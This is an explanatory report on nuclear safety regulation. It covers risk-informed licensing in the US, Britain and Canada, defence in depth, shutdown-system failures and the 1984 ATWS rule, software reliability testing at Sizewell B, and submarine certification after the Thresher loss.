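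The NRC divides the review of defence in depth into seven considerations: the balance between layers of protection, reliance on procedures in place of equipment, redundancy, common-cause failure, the physical barriers, human error and the plant's original design criteria. Common-cause failure is probably the hardest for the pump. If the plant has several pumps of one model and tests them all less often, a bad batch of lubricant could disable them all for up to three months. The PRA may include some shared failures of this kind, but the owner must also assess common-cause failure without relying on the model. If the owner offered weekly inspections to make up for the missing tests, it would have to show that it was not relying too heavily on people to compensate for less reliable equipment.

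The owner then has to consider what the PRA leaves out. Some PRAs cover only a reactor running at power, or omit earthquakes. If the pump mattered most after an earthquake and the PRA omitted earthquakes, the figure of 0.0000005 would be too low. The NRC accepts a reasoned argument that an omitted hazard would not change the decision, but the argument has to be stronger when the calculated result is close to a guideline. The NRC also acknowledges that nobody has a method for estimating some contributions to risk, such as how an organisation's performance affects safety.

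After approval, the owner keeps records of how the pump performs. If faults turn out to occur once in 20 years instead of once in 100, the longer interval adds 0.0000025 accidents a year, which puts the change in the second row. Finding that out takes time, because even at the worse rate, a plant with four such pumps would see only one fault every five years on average. Pooling records from many plants would help.

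An owner could also make a long series of small requests. 160 changes of this size would bring the plant from 0.00002 to the benchmark of 0.0001, though each would look negligible alone. The NRC therefore expects the decision to account for the cumulative effect and the PRA to include changes already made to the plant. Owners may combine several changes in one request so that improvements offset increases, but they should not offset a higher risk from a fairly common event with a lower risk from a rare one such as an earthquake. Rare events usually have the least certain frequencies, so the owner would be accepting a fairly well-known increase in risk in exchange for a reduction that might not be real.

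### Britain and Canada

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks for design-basis analysis, probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and severe accident analysis, according to the principles in its 2024 guidance to inspectors, *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights*. Severe accident analysis covers accidents that could give people off the site a dose above 100 millisieverts, or that move a lot of radioactive material within the plant and so strain the remaining barriers. (Natural sources give most people two or three millisieverts a year.) Together, the three analyses must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

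Under the American guide, an owner meets the fourth principle if the request adds very little risk. A British owner also has numerical targets, but under ALARP must show that no reasonable further reduction in risk is available. For the pump, the owner would have to show that monthly testing was burdensome enough to justify dropping it. ONR considers PSA the only tool that can compare the importance of different equipment and proposed design changes across a whole plant. British owners can also use PSA to help set the event frequencies in their design-basis analysis, so the two methods are not entirely separate.

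Fixed limits can depend on how often an event happens. Britain's dose targets are stricter for frequent faults than for rare ones. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Guidance on the Use of Deterministic and Probabilistic Criteria in Decision-making*, now archived, gives two limits of this kind. The people most at risk at or beyond the site boundary may receive up to 0.5 millisieverts from an event that engineers expect during the plant's life, and up to 20 millisieverts from a design-basis accident. For plants first licensed before 2008, these are targets rather than limits. Within each class, the same limit applies whatever the event's exact frequency.

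The Canadian guidance also deals with a question that the American table leaves to judgment, which is how much weight a risk estimate should have beside the fixed rules. Whatever the estimate, a plant must still comply with its licence and keep its defence in depth and its margins. The regulator then compares the plant's estimated frequencies with numerical safety goals. For core damage, the goal is 0.0001 a year for plants first licensed before 2008 and 0.00001 for newer ones. What follows depends on the distance:

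- If the frequency is more than ten times lower than the goal, the regulator does not expect further reductions.
- If it is below the goal but within a factor of ten, the owner must look for ways to reduce the risk, and can reject one only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.
- If it is above the goal, the owner must compensate for the excess.

In the United States, the plant with the pump easily passed with its figure of 0.0000205. Under the Canadian guidance, an older plant with this figure would be within a factor of ten of its goal, so the regulator would want to hear about possible improvements. A newer plant would miss its goal and have to compensate. The American guide focuses on how much risk a change adds, while the Canadian guidance focuses on the plant's resulting total risk. The Canadian test is better at catching a plant that is already risky,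 but it depends more on the estimated total, which is usually less certain than the effect of one change.

*Blending deterministic and probabilistic arguments in the regulatory decision making* (Hessel, 2010) calls the Canadian approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". A risk-informed regulator weighs the PSA's results together with fixed requirements, operating experience and prudence, whereas a risk-based one applies the results rigidly. By that definition, the American and British approaches are risk-informed too.

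### Is defence in depth a requirement or a remedy?

Regulators who combine fixed limits with risk estimates have to decide what to do when the two conflict. Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) shows that a layer of protection contributes almost nothing to safety. The plant's owner will want to remove it, and opponents will answer that the layer is there for accidents the PRA does not include.

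In 1999 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) thought such objections had become too easy to make. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, it complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had delayed new limits on leaking steam generator tubes and rules for digital control systems. An attached paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers attributed the problem to two different ideas of what defence in depth is.

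Those whom Sorensen and his co-authors call structuralists treat defense in depth as a requirement in its own right. Engineers ask of each barrier or safety feature, "What if this fails?", and add another, until the plant has protections to prevent accidents, stop those that begin, and limit the harm from any that continue. A reactor must have a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely it is to need them. Sorensen and his co-authors accept that the American rules developed this way and that the results had been good for safety.

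Rationalists treat defence in depth as compensation for what analysts don't know. They set numerical criteria, use a PRA to show that the plant meets them, and then assess how uncertain the result is. They consider extra layers justified where the uncertainty is large.

The rationalists' best argument is that regulators can keep asking the structuralist question about every new barrier. Without some measure of how much protection is enough, they can demand another layer indefinitely or refuse to give up a useless one. Regulators who ask the question about one barrier at a time can also miss accidents that involve several systems. Sorensen and his co-authors give the example of a leak from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into connected low-pressure piping, which can carry radioactive water past the containment. Engineers did not identify this as a significant accident until they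 had PRA.

Structuralists can reply that a PRA can't measure the uncertainty that matters most. A PRA that shows little uncertainty but has a large omission, like the one that left out the flood, would lead engineers to add few extra layers to a plant that needed them. In its 2018 guide, the NRC says the size of such omissions is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and it values defence in depth partly as protection against them.

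Rationalists and structuralists can disagree about whether a plant needs a containment. A plant with a core damage frequency of 0.000005 a year, or one core melt in 200,000 years, would be below the benchmark of 0.00001 a year for large early releases even if every melt caused one. A strict rationalist could conclude that the plant needs no containment, and the ACRS acknowledged that its rationalist view allowed this. A structuralist would insist on one because the estimated core damage frequency is the claim most likely to be wrong.

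As a compromise, Sorensen and his co-authors proposed being structuralist about the main lines of defence and rationalist about everything below them. Every plant would have some prevention and some containment, and PRA would help determine how much of each to have and which smaller protections to add. The ACRS used fire as an example of the lower level. To estimate how often a fire will destroy the cables of two redundant systems at once, analysts multiply the rate of fires by subjective guesses at how many are large enough and how many start where they could damage both sets of cables. The resulting estimate is weak, so the committee wanted strict controls and regular inspections in those locations. The fire analyses also left out the effects of smoke, so it suggested barriers to stop smoke from spreading. Both measures are fixed rules that cover gaps found by examining the PRA.

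For risks that a PRA can measure, the ACRS wanted the NRC to set a maximum acceptable uncertainty as well as a maximum frequency. A plant with a good average estimate but too much uncertainty would have to improve its containment, for instance, or reduce the frequency further. To allow for what the PRA leaves out, the committee suggested making the limit on measured uncertainty stricter. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody can calculate how much stricter the limit should be. The committee conceded that its proposal would require considerable judgment and did not settle the matter.

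The 2018 guide is close to the compromise. It applies the rationalist idea that redundancy should be in proportion to how often a plant will need it and how bad a failure would be. But an owner can't use PRA results alone to show that the main layers are still in balance, and must consider each layer in turn.

### The American rules of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that commercial reactor developers can use instead of the older Parts 50 and 52. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, PRA is largely complementary under the older rules but central to Part 53. Applicants propose their own overall risk measures and target levels. They then use PRA in planning for emergencies and security, and in deciding which equipment is important to safety.

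This last use, called safety classification, gives the model more influence than it had over the pump. Equipment in a higher class has to meet stricter requirements. If analysts overlook an accident, the equipment that would stop it may seem unimportant and be put in a lower class. The omission can then weaken the plant itself as well as make the risk estimate too low.

Analysts also have less experience to work with when a design is new. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) is a guide to judging PRAs for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. It was revised in August, four years after the first version, and is still for trial use. Independent review is also shrinking. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and cut the advisory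 committee's work to the legal minimum.

A second set of rules, the proposed Part 57, covers microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify, a reactor must meet two fixed conditions, according to the National Law Review. An accident must not give anyone at the site boundary a dose above 1 rem (10 millisieverts), and the reactor may not contain more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. To show that they meet the dose limit, applicants can analyse either a pessimistic accident meant to cover all others or the worst accident they consider credible, leaving out physically unrealistic assumptions.

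The fuel limit is the more interesting of the two because it does not depend on any analysis of accidents. A reactor with little fuel has less material to release and less decay heat to remove, even in an accident nobody has thought of. The NRC calls the limit an additional measure of defence in depth. The limit is crude because ten tonnes of fuel that has been in a reactor for years is far more dangerous than ten tonnes of fresh fuel, and the NRC asked the public whether a performance-based criterion should replace it. Part 57 is less structuralist about emergency planning. The NRC would not define an emergency planning zone around these reactors because it expects the consequences of an accident to be low.

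The broadest proposal came on 1 July 2026. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page document with 17 measures, many of them affecting Parts 50 and 52. One would widen the use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. Another would define "design basis event" so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

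Nieh said that the proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Supporters have some good evidence. The existing rules were developed around large water-cooled reactors, and the NRC finds that they can be a poor guide to which parts matter in other designs. During the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the owner had to ask permission for design changes that the NRC thinks may not have been important to safety. Such requests take engineers' and inspectors' time away from more serious problems. The new routes are also optional, so developers can keep using the fixed rules.

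In the 2018 guide on licensing changes, NRC staff argued for keeping the margin. The NRC had considered a looser system that could have let owners drop every measure not strictly needed for adequate protection, the legal minimum. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry. Those reasons are stronger for designs that have hardly run at all. Offering a choice of routes also has a drawback, since a developer can pick the one that is least demanding for its design.

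The word "credible" deserves the most scrutiny. Any list of events must omit some, and a definition based on evidence is better than an unstated one. But there is little evidence about rare events, and managers at Fukushima had doubted a predicted wave height that turned out to be about right. A rule that limits the list to credible events is safest if the plant also has some protection against events not on the list, but owners will find that protection the hardest to justify with a PRA.

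## Reactor shutdown systems: redundancy, shared failures and software

In the 1970s, American reactor manufacturers and plant owners argued that plants should not have to survive an accident in which the reactor fails to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, because it was too unlikely. Their argument depended on the shutdown system having a very low probability of failure, which nobody had enough operating experience to confirm. The NRC settled the matter with a fixed requirement for extra equipment, but only after shutdown systems had failed at two American plants.

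### How a reactor shuts itself down

Inserting enough control rods into a reactor's core stops the chain reaction, because the rods absorb neutrons. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets powered through two circuit breakers hold the rods up. If either breaker opens, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core. In a boiling water reactor, hydraulic pistons drive the rods in. Engineers call this rapid insertion a scram, or a trip.

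The protection system shuts down the reactor when a sensor reading, such as pressure, water level or neutron flux, crosses a set point. Designers place the set point below the fixed limit because sensors are imperfect and rods take time to act. Suppose the pressure must not exceed 2,750 pounds per square inch (psi). In the worst event on the list, it rises by 40 psi a second, a sensor may read 30 psi too low, and the rods take effect three seconds after the reading crosses the set point. The pressure could then climb 150 psi above the set point, so the set point can't be higher than 2,600 psi. A much lower set point would shut down the reactor during harmless fluctuations.

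The protection system only has to check whether a few readings are within their limits, which is much easier than modelling everything in the core to predict what the reactor will do next. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older safety-critical systems, describes these limits on pressure, temperature, flux and flow as a "viability domain", a region of operation in which the system stays safe.

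A typical system has four channels, each with its own sensors, and shuts the reactor down when any two of them send a trip signal. This prevents a single faulty channel from causing a needless shutdown, and the system can still shut the reactor down if two channels are dead.

Designers have to meet three requirements, each aimed at a different kind of failure:

- Redundancy keeps one broken part from disabling the system.
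- Independence keeps a fault, such as a fire or a short circuit, from spreading between channels. It also applies between the instruments that control the reactor and those that protect it. In 1958 a failure in instruments that did both jobs caused an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho.
- Fail-safe action keeps a loss of power from disabling the protection. If the electricity fails, the magnets release the rods.

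Fail-safe design requires a safe state that the system can enter when something fails. A power station can usually shut down its reactor for a while, as long as it removes the decay heat, but a submarine whose reactor shuts down loses its main propulsion.

### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose a reactor has two channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that neither works is

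$$0.05 \times 0.001 + (0.95 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 20,000, which is fifty times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures. Analysts call the 5% a beta factor.

Adding more channels hardly helps. A system that needs two votes out of four fails when three channels fail, which would happen about once in 250 million demands if faults of the same frequency were independent. If 5% of failures disable all four channels, the system still fails about once in 20,000 demands. Designers can do better by reducing the shared fraction. With two channels and a beta factor of 1%, the system fails about once in 90,000 demands. Designers usually reduce the shared fraction through diversity, which means using equipment that differs in design, manufacturer or operating principle.

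The Kahl reactor in Germany had a shared failure of this kind in 1963. According to the NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), the plant had fitted a complete new set of relays to its shutdown system. The relays were designed to be fail-safe, with a current holding the contacts closed so that any loss of power would open them. But the manufacturer had not properly heat-cured a protective coating. After about two weeks in service, heat from the relays' coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts closed, so cutting the power would not have opened any of them.

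The plant had tested the new relays before restarting, but the fault needed two weeks of heat to develop, so the test couldn't reveal it. A later routine test found it before the relays were needed in an accident. The relays had a long and successful history, and the trouble seems to have begun when their manufacturer moved the factory, a cause that would be hard to foresee when drawing up a fault tree.

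### The American dispute

Regulators named the accident an "anticipated transient without scram". It can begin with a disturbance as ordinary as a pump stopping. If the disturbance cuts the reactor off from its normal cooling and the control rods fail to insert, pressure can rise enough to threaten the vessel and its piping, and the water can start to fall below the top of the core within minutes.

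In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's advisory committee on reactor safeguards, warned that a shared failure could disable the shutdown system just when it was needed to respond to a disturbance. The manufacturers studied the problem and concluded that the probability of this happening was negligible, although the consequences could include a burst vessel.

In 1973 the AEC's regulatory staff took the position that plants had to deal with the accident anyway. Shutdown systems had to be extraordinarily reliable because disturbances were frequent and the number of reactors was growing every year. The staff doubted that anyone could demonstrate such reliability for a system exposed to shared failures, though they did not claim that the systems were unreliable. Reactors whose owners applied to build them after October 1976 would need a second, different shutdown system. Most earlier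 ones would need whatever changes made the consequences acceptable. A letter in the NRC's files shows that the advisory committee agreed, because experience with existing systems was too limited to give enough assurance.

The industry's research institute, EPRI, called the matter a "nonproblem" in its journal and produced its own estimate, which the NRC staff compared with their own.

| Estimate | Experience used | Failures counted | Probability of failure on demand, 50% confidence | Same, 95% confidence |
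|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | About 110,000 demands on power and naval reactors | 0 | 0.000003 | 0.000013 |
| AEC staff, 1973 | About 1,600 reactor-years, including naval and other military reactors | 2 | 0.000069 | 0.00016 |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Nearly 700 reactor-years of power reactors | 1 | 0.00011 | 0.0003 |

The central estimates differ by a factor of almost 40, largely because the analysts disagreed about what to count. EPRI estimated the navy's record from conversations with people who knew its practice. NRC staff reviewed the navy's systems with navy personnel and concluded that EPRI had misread the record. They left the navy's record out because outsiders could not check classified data.

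EPRI also excluded Kahl, arguing that the manufacturer had corrected the fault. The staff rightly replied that if a system has ten ways of failing, each expected once in 10,000 reactor-years, one of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, and correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk. Nobody knew how many ways a shutdown system could fail, so nobody could say how much the repair at Kahl had reduced the risk.

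The staff settled on 0.00003 failures per demand, allowing for some improvement in newer systems. With about six serious disturbances a year, a reactor would fail to shut down about 0.0002 times a year, 200 times the staff's objective of one unacceptable event in a million reactor-years. Even the industry's most favourable assumptions, EPRI's 0.000003 failures per demand and three serious disturbances a year, give nine failures per million reactor-years, nine times the objective. Some plants could have survived such a failure without core damage, so the gap was smaller for them.

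The manufacturers had also calculated estimates from the failure rates of individual parts, and many of these estimates were very small. The staff gave them little weight because the calculations either left out shared failures or included them by arbitrary methods. *Anticipated transients without scram*, a later article in *Nuclear Safety*, argued that the accident was an insignificant part of the total risk even under pessimistic models, which predicted more failures than had occurred. But with so few failures on record, the true rate could easily have been several times higher or lower than the observed rate.

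By 1979 the staff no longer wanted to base the decision on a numerical target. Hanauer (1979), in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?*, explained that an internal NRC committee had criticised the staff's heavy reliance on probabilities and that the Lewis panel had found such estimates less certain than they looked. The staff still thought risk estimates had helped them understand the problem, and they still wanted changes to the plants, but they now proposed to choose those changes by engineering judgment. The Three Mile Island accident then delayed the decision again.

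### Browns Ferry, Salem and the rule of 1984

On 28 June 1980, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tried to shut down the reactor, but 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go all the way in. Inserting them all took four attempts and nearly 15 minutes. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the failure to a probable blockage in the pipes that carried water away from the pistons. Each rod had its own piston, but half of the pistons drained to the same place. Two years earlier, manufacturers had defended their rod drives as extremely resistant to shared failures.

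The failures at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey were electrical. On 22 February 1983, the protection system correctly sent a signal to trip the reactor, but neither breaker opened, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. They did not notice that the automatic system had failed, so they restarted the reactor with the same breakers. On 25 February, both breakers again failed to open after a correct trip signal, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand after about 30 seconds.

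NRC's *Issue 75*, a summary of the agency's response, attributes the failure to improper maintenance, which had caused excessive wear in the undervoltage attachment, the part of each breaker that receives the trip signal. The attachment is fail-safe only against loss of power. It opens the breaker when its voltage disappears, but here the mechanism itself was stuck. The manual trip worked because it also used a separate relay in each breaker, as *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* records. That relay is not fail-safe, because it needs power to act.

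Before Salem, other plants had reported failures of one breaker in a pair, which did no harm because the other breaker worked. But when poor maintenance causes one breaker to fail, that failure is a warning that the other may soon fail too. After Salem, the NRC required plants with this kind of breaker to connect the second relay to the automatic signal, and required all plants to improve maintenance and testing.

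In July 1983 the staff recommended an industry-wide rule. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) sets out the arguments. Opponents could say that the existing systems already met approved standards and that the NRC could deal separately with badly maintained plants. The staff replied that the systems faced about ten demands a year and that redundancy did not protect them against shared failures, which had now happened. Most of the public comments on earlier drafts came from utilities, and the most frequent comment was that no rule was needed.

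To choose the equipment, analysts built simplified event trees for each type of reactor, estimated how much each possible addition would reduce the risk, and compared that reduction with the cost. According to the Federal Register, a large, automatic system for injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons, would have cut the remaining risk at boiling water reactors by a factor of about seven. But it would have cost about $24 million per existing plant, so the NRC did not require those plants to add one. The comparison favored a second scram system for most reactor types, but the NRC required it mainly because it prevented the accident and reduced the opportunities for shared failure.

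The resulting rule, in the eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, contains no failure probability. It requires:

- in every pressurised water reactor, equipment that differs from the ordinary trip system and automatically stops the turbine and starts backup cooling;
- in those made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox, a separate scram system of a different design;
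- in every boiling water reactor, another way to trigger the rods, a system for injecting boron, and equipment that stops the recirculation pumps.

Stopping those pumps alone cuts the power to about 30% within a minute or so. An inspector can check that the required equipment is installed, differs from the original system and is independent of it, without deciding whether the original system fails once in 10,000 demands or once in 300,000. But as of August 2026, the rule still did not require a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors, which include Salem's. The NRC had put off that question to a separate proposal so that the public could comment on it.

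Nearly two decades later, the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) judged the rule effective. It reported that automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997 and that no shutdown system had failed completely since 1984. Lochbaum objects that fewer scrams and better maintenance account for most of the improvement and would have come without the rule. He is probably right about much of the measured improvement. But the extra equipment is meant for unforeseen shared failures, and a record without such a failure can't show how well the equipment would work. Even in 2003, the estimated probability of failure on demand ranged from 0.0000018 to 0.000057, a factor of about 30.

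### Sizewell B: four channels, one program

Software makes shared failure worse. Four computers running the same faulty program will all give the same wrong answer to the same readings, whereas four pumps of the same design wear at slightly different rates. The beta factor for program faults is therefore close to 100%, and adding channels gives no protection against them.

This was a central difficulty at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England that started up in the mid-1990s. Its primary protection system runs on computers and has the usual four channels, two of which must vote for a shutdown. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, records a minister's explanation that the primary system would protect against all faults, while a second system without computers would cover the "less unlikely" ones.

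Arithmetic supports the division. Suppose the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands. A fault that happens every year would then go unprotected once in 10,000 years, which is too often if the core would melt. A fault expected once in 10,000 years would coincide with a failed primary system only once in 100 million years. So designers need the hard-wired backup mainly for the frequent faults and can keep it simple.

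The nuclear inspectorate required an acceptable safety case before the software could enter service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) assessed the two systems separately and found that each met its reliability requirement. An assigned rate of shared failure limited the reliability claimed for each system more than random breakdowns did. For software-based systems in general, British nuclear inspectors have treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure that current techniques can justify.

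Engineers checked the Sizewell software in several ways. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers static analysis, in which engineers examine a program mathematically without running it. Other engineers compared the program as written with the contents of the memory chips, since translation into machine code could introduce errors that even a perfect analysis of the original would not detect. Engineers also ran the system against simulated reactor faults to see whether it tripped when it should.

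### How many tests are enough?

Engineers can work out how many failure-free tests they need in the same way as the 59 computer runs for a pipe break. A protection system that fails with probability $p$ on each demand has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of passing $n$ independent tests in a row. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true failure probability is no higher than $p$, they choose $n$ so that this chance is only $1-C$:

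$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For one failure in 10,000 demands and 99% confidence, $n$ is about 46,000. The table is based on five minutes per test, because each simulated fault has to develop at a realistic speed.

| Failure probability to show | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
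| One in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| One in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| One in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 44 years |

The formula also explains the impasse in the American dispute. NRC staff calculated that showing a failure probability of one in a million would take 58,000 reactor-years of monthly tests without a failure, even at 50% confidence, and about 250,000 reactor-years at 95%. The first figure amounts to about 700,000 tests, as the formula predicts. For EPRI's 110,000 demands, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.000006 at 50% confidence. This is twice what EPRI had reported, which matches the factor-of-two error the staff found in EPRI's calculation.

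The count of 46,000 tests is valid only if the tests resemble the demands the plant will make, in roughly the right proportions. Testing 46,000 versions of a pump failure would show very little about how the program responds to a broken pipe. Someone must also know the correct response to each test. The count assumes no failures, and allowing for one raises it to about 66,000. If programmers fix the fault, they have a new program and should in principle start the tests again.

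Two papers from 1993 argued that testing falls far short of demonstrating the low failure rates that some industries want. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, a target taken from airliners. Showing that a system meets this target with 99% confidence would require 4.6 billion hours of operation without failure, or about 525,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 525 years.

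Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined how well a failure-free record predicts future success when engineers know nothing else about the system. If every failure probability from zero to one seems equally likely beforehand, the chance that $n$ successes will be followed by another $n$ is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half. A program that has passed 46,000 tests therefore has roughly an even chance of passing 46,000 more. Engineers need some other reason to expect success over a period thousands of times longer.

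One possible reason is that engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But the specification may be wrong. For example, a program could be proven to trip a reactor at 2,600 pounds per square inch when the set point should have been 2,500. Bloomfield and Rushby find that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier step of setting those requirements.

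Engineers can also take into account what they knew before testing, such as how simple the program is and its developers' record. Suppose they are 95% sure that the program has no dangerous fault, and think that any such fault would show up once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 successful tests, the chance of a fault drops from 5% to 0.3%. But if the fault would show up only once in 10,000 demands, the chance drops only to 3.8%. So the tests are good at ruling out faults that show up often, but for rarer faults the engineers still rely mostly on their initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but doubted that anyone could justify a prior belief strong enough to reach the most extreme targets.

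The remaining answer is to use two diverse systems. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, a few thousand tests of each would support a claim of about one failure in a million demands for the pair. But the failures may not be independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain, probably because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often two versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the pair's reliability directly.

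A hard-wired backup like Sizewell B's is better than a second program because it cannot share a software fault with the first system and can be simple enough to examine thoroughly. However, its designers could still have misunderstood the same reactor fault as the programmers did. Diversity is therefore good engineering, but it is a poor basis for multiplying the two systems' small failure probabilities as if they were independent.

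### How regulators treat digital protection now

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects the operator of a computer-based safety system to show separately that its developers worked to a high standard throughout and that independent checks of the finished product, including tests, support confidence in it. Without a strong justification, ONR's guidance has generally limited the reliability an operator can claim for complex technology to about one failure in ten demands. ONR's definition of a safety system covers everything from detecting the fault to acting on it, together with supporting services such as maintenance and calibration. Salem's breakers failed because of problems in these supporting services.

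In the United States, under a policy that the NRC's commissioners adopted in 1993, applicants assume that a shared software fault has disabled the digital protection system, then check whether the plant could cope with each event in its safety analysis. Where it couldn't, they need another means of protection that is unlikely to have the same fault. They can use realistic assumptions in this analysis because an accident and a software failure should rarely coincide. The method resembles the single failure criterion, except that the assumed failure disables every channel at once. Applicants also don't have to estimate how often the software fails.

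In 2023 the commissioners made the policy more flexible. Applicants may now use a PRA to argue that a particular shared failure adds too little risk to need a separate diverse system, and that other measures are enough. This could save plants from installing backups of little value, but it requires an estimate of how likely the shared failure is, which the fixed assumption had made unnecessary. Research for ONR found that analysts lack guidance on producing realistic failure probabilities for software, and that without realistic figures, software failures can artificially dominate a plant's estimated risk. An estimate that is too low makes the backup look unnecessary.

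## Submarines: worst-case design, certification, and the conflict between reactor and hull

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving submarines and had recently left a shipyard.

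The Navy has never established exactly why USS Thresher sank. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze in the pipes and restricted the airflow, so the tanks emptied too slowly to offset the flooding.

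Depth makes each of these problems worse. At 400 metres, about 25 tonnes of water a minute would come through an open pipe 10 centimetres across. The pressure is about 40 times that at the surface, so a given amount of compressed air pushes out only about a fortieth as much water. A submarine can also drive itself upwards with its control planes, which work like small wings. Their lift is proportional to the square of the boat's speed, so it drops to a quarter at half speed and to zero when the boat stops.

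Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could manage without delaying the boat, and found 14% substandard. At that rate more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. Had the 145 been a random sample, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from about 250 to 600. Most substandard joints would probably have held, but a boat with 3,000 joints needs every one of them to hold. If 400 were bad, and each had an invented one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a deep dive, the chance of at least one failure would be

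$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

Some specialists dispute that flooding came first. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustic analyst who testified at the inquiry, later argued that recordings from seabed hydrophones pointed to an electrical failure that stopped the reactor's coolant pumps. He found no sign of flooding before the hull collapsed, though a jet of water at that depth should have been very loud. In their last clear message to their escort ship, the crew reported only minor difficulties and an attempt to blow the tanks. The Navy began releasing the inquiry's records in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued for them, but the records have not settled the dispute.

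In both accounts, the boat lost propulsion and could not blow its tanks fast enough, but the accounts imply different fixes. If Rule is right, better pipe joints would not have saved Thresher, although a working ballast system might have.

### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines, and in June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The program aims to keep seawater out of the boat and to let the boat recover if some gets in. It deliberately leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programs.

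For each part, such as a valve in a seawater pipe, engineers first decide whether it is inside the SUBSAFE boundary. The boundary includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, every system that contains seawater or is exposed to it, and the systems the crew would need to recover from flooding. Each class of submarine has books of diagrams that mark what is inside. The Navy has redrawn the boundary, partly because submarines have become better at recovering from flooding.

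Because the valve is inside, everyone who handles it has to produce objective quality evidence. In an account of a joint study with the Navy, NASA (2002) defines this as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service that rests on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. For the valve, it would include records of the metal, the welds, the inspections and the pressure tests, each signed by the person responsible. Sullivan said bluntly that if records are missing, the Navy can't certify the part, however skilled the worker or good the weld. Under this rule, most of Thresher's joints would have failed certification because nobody had inspected them.

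The shipyard and the government office that supervises it then state formally that the work complies. The manager of the submarine's construction or overhaul collects the documents for review by the technical authority, which sets the requirements, and the safety office, which checks compliance. If the certifying official approves after hearing any dissent, the boat goes to sea for trials. A second review follows before it may operate without restrictions.

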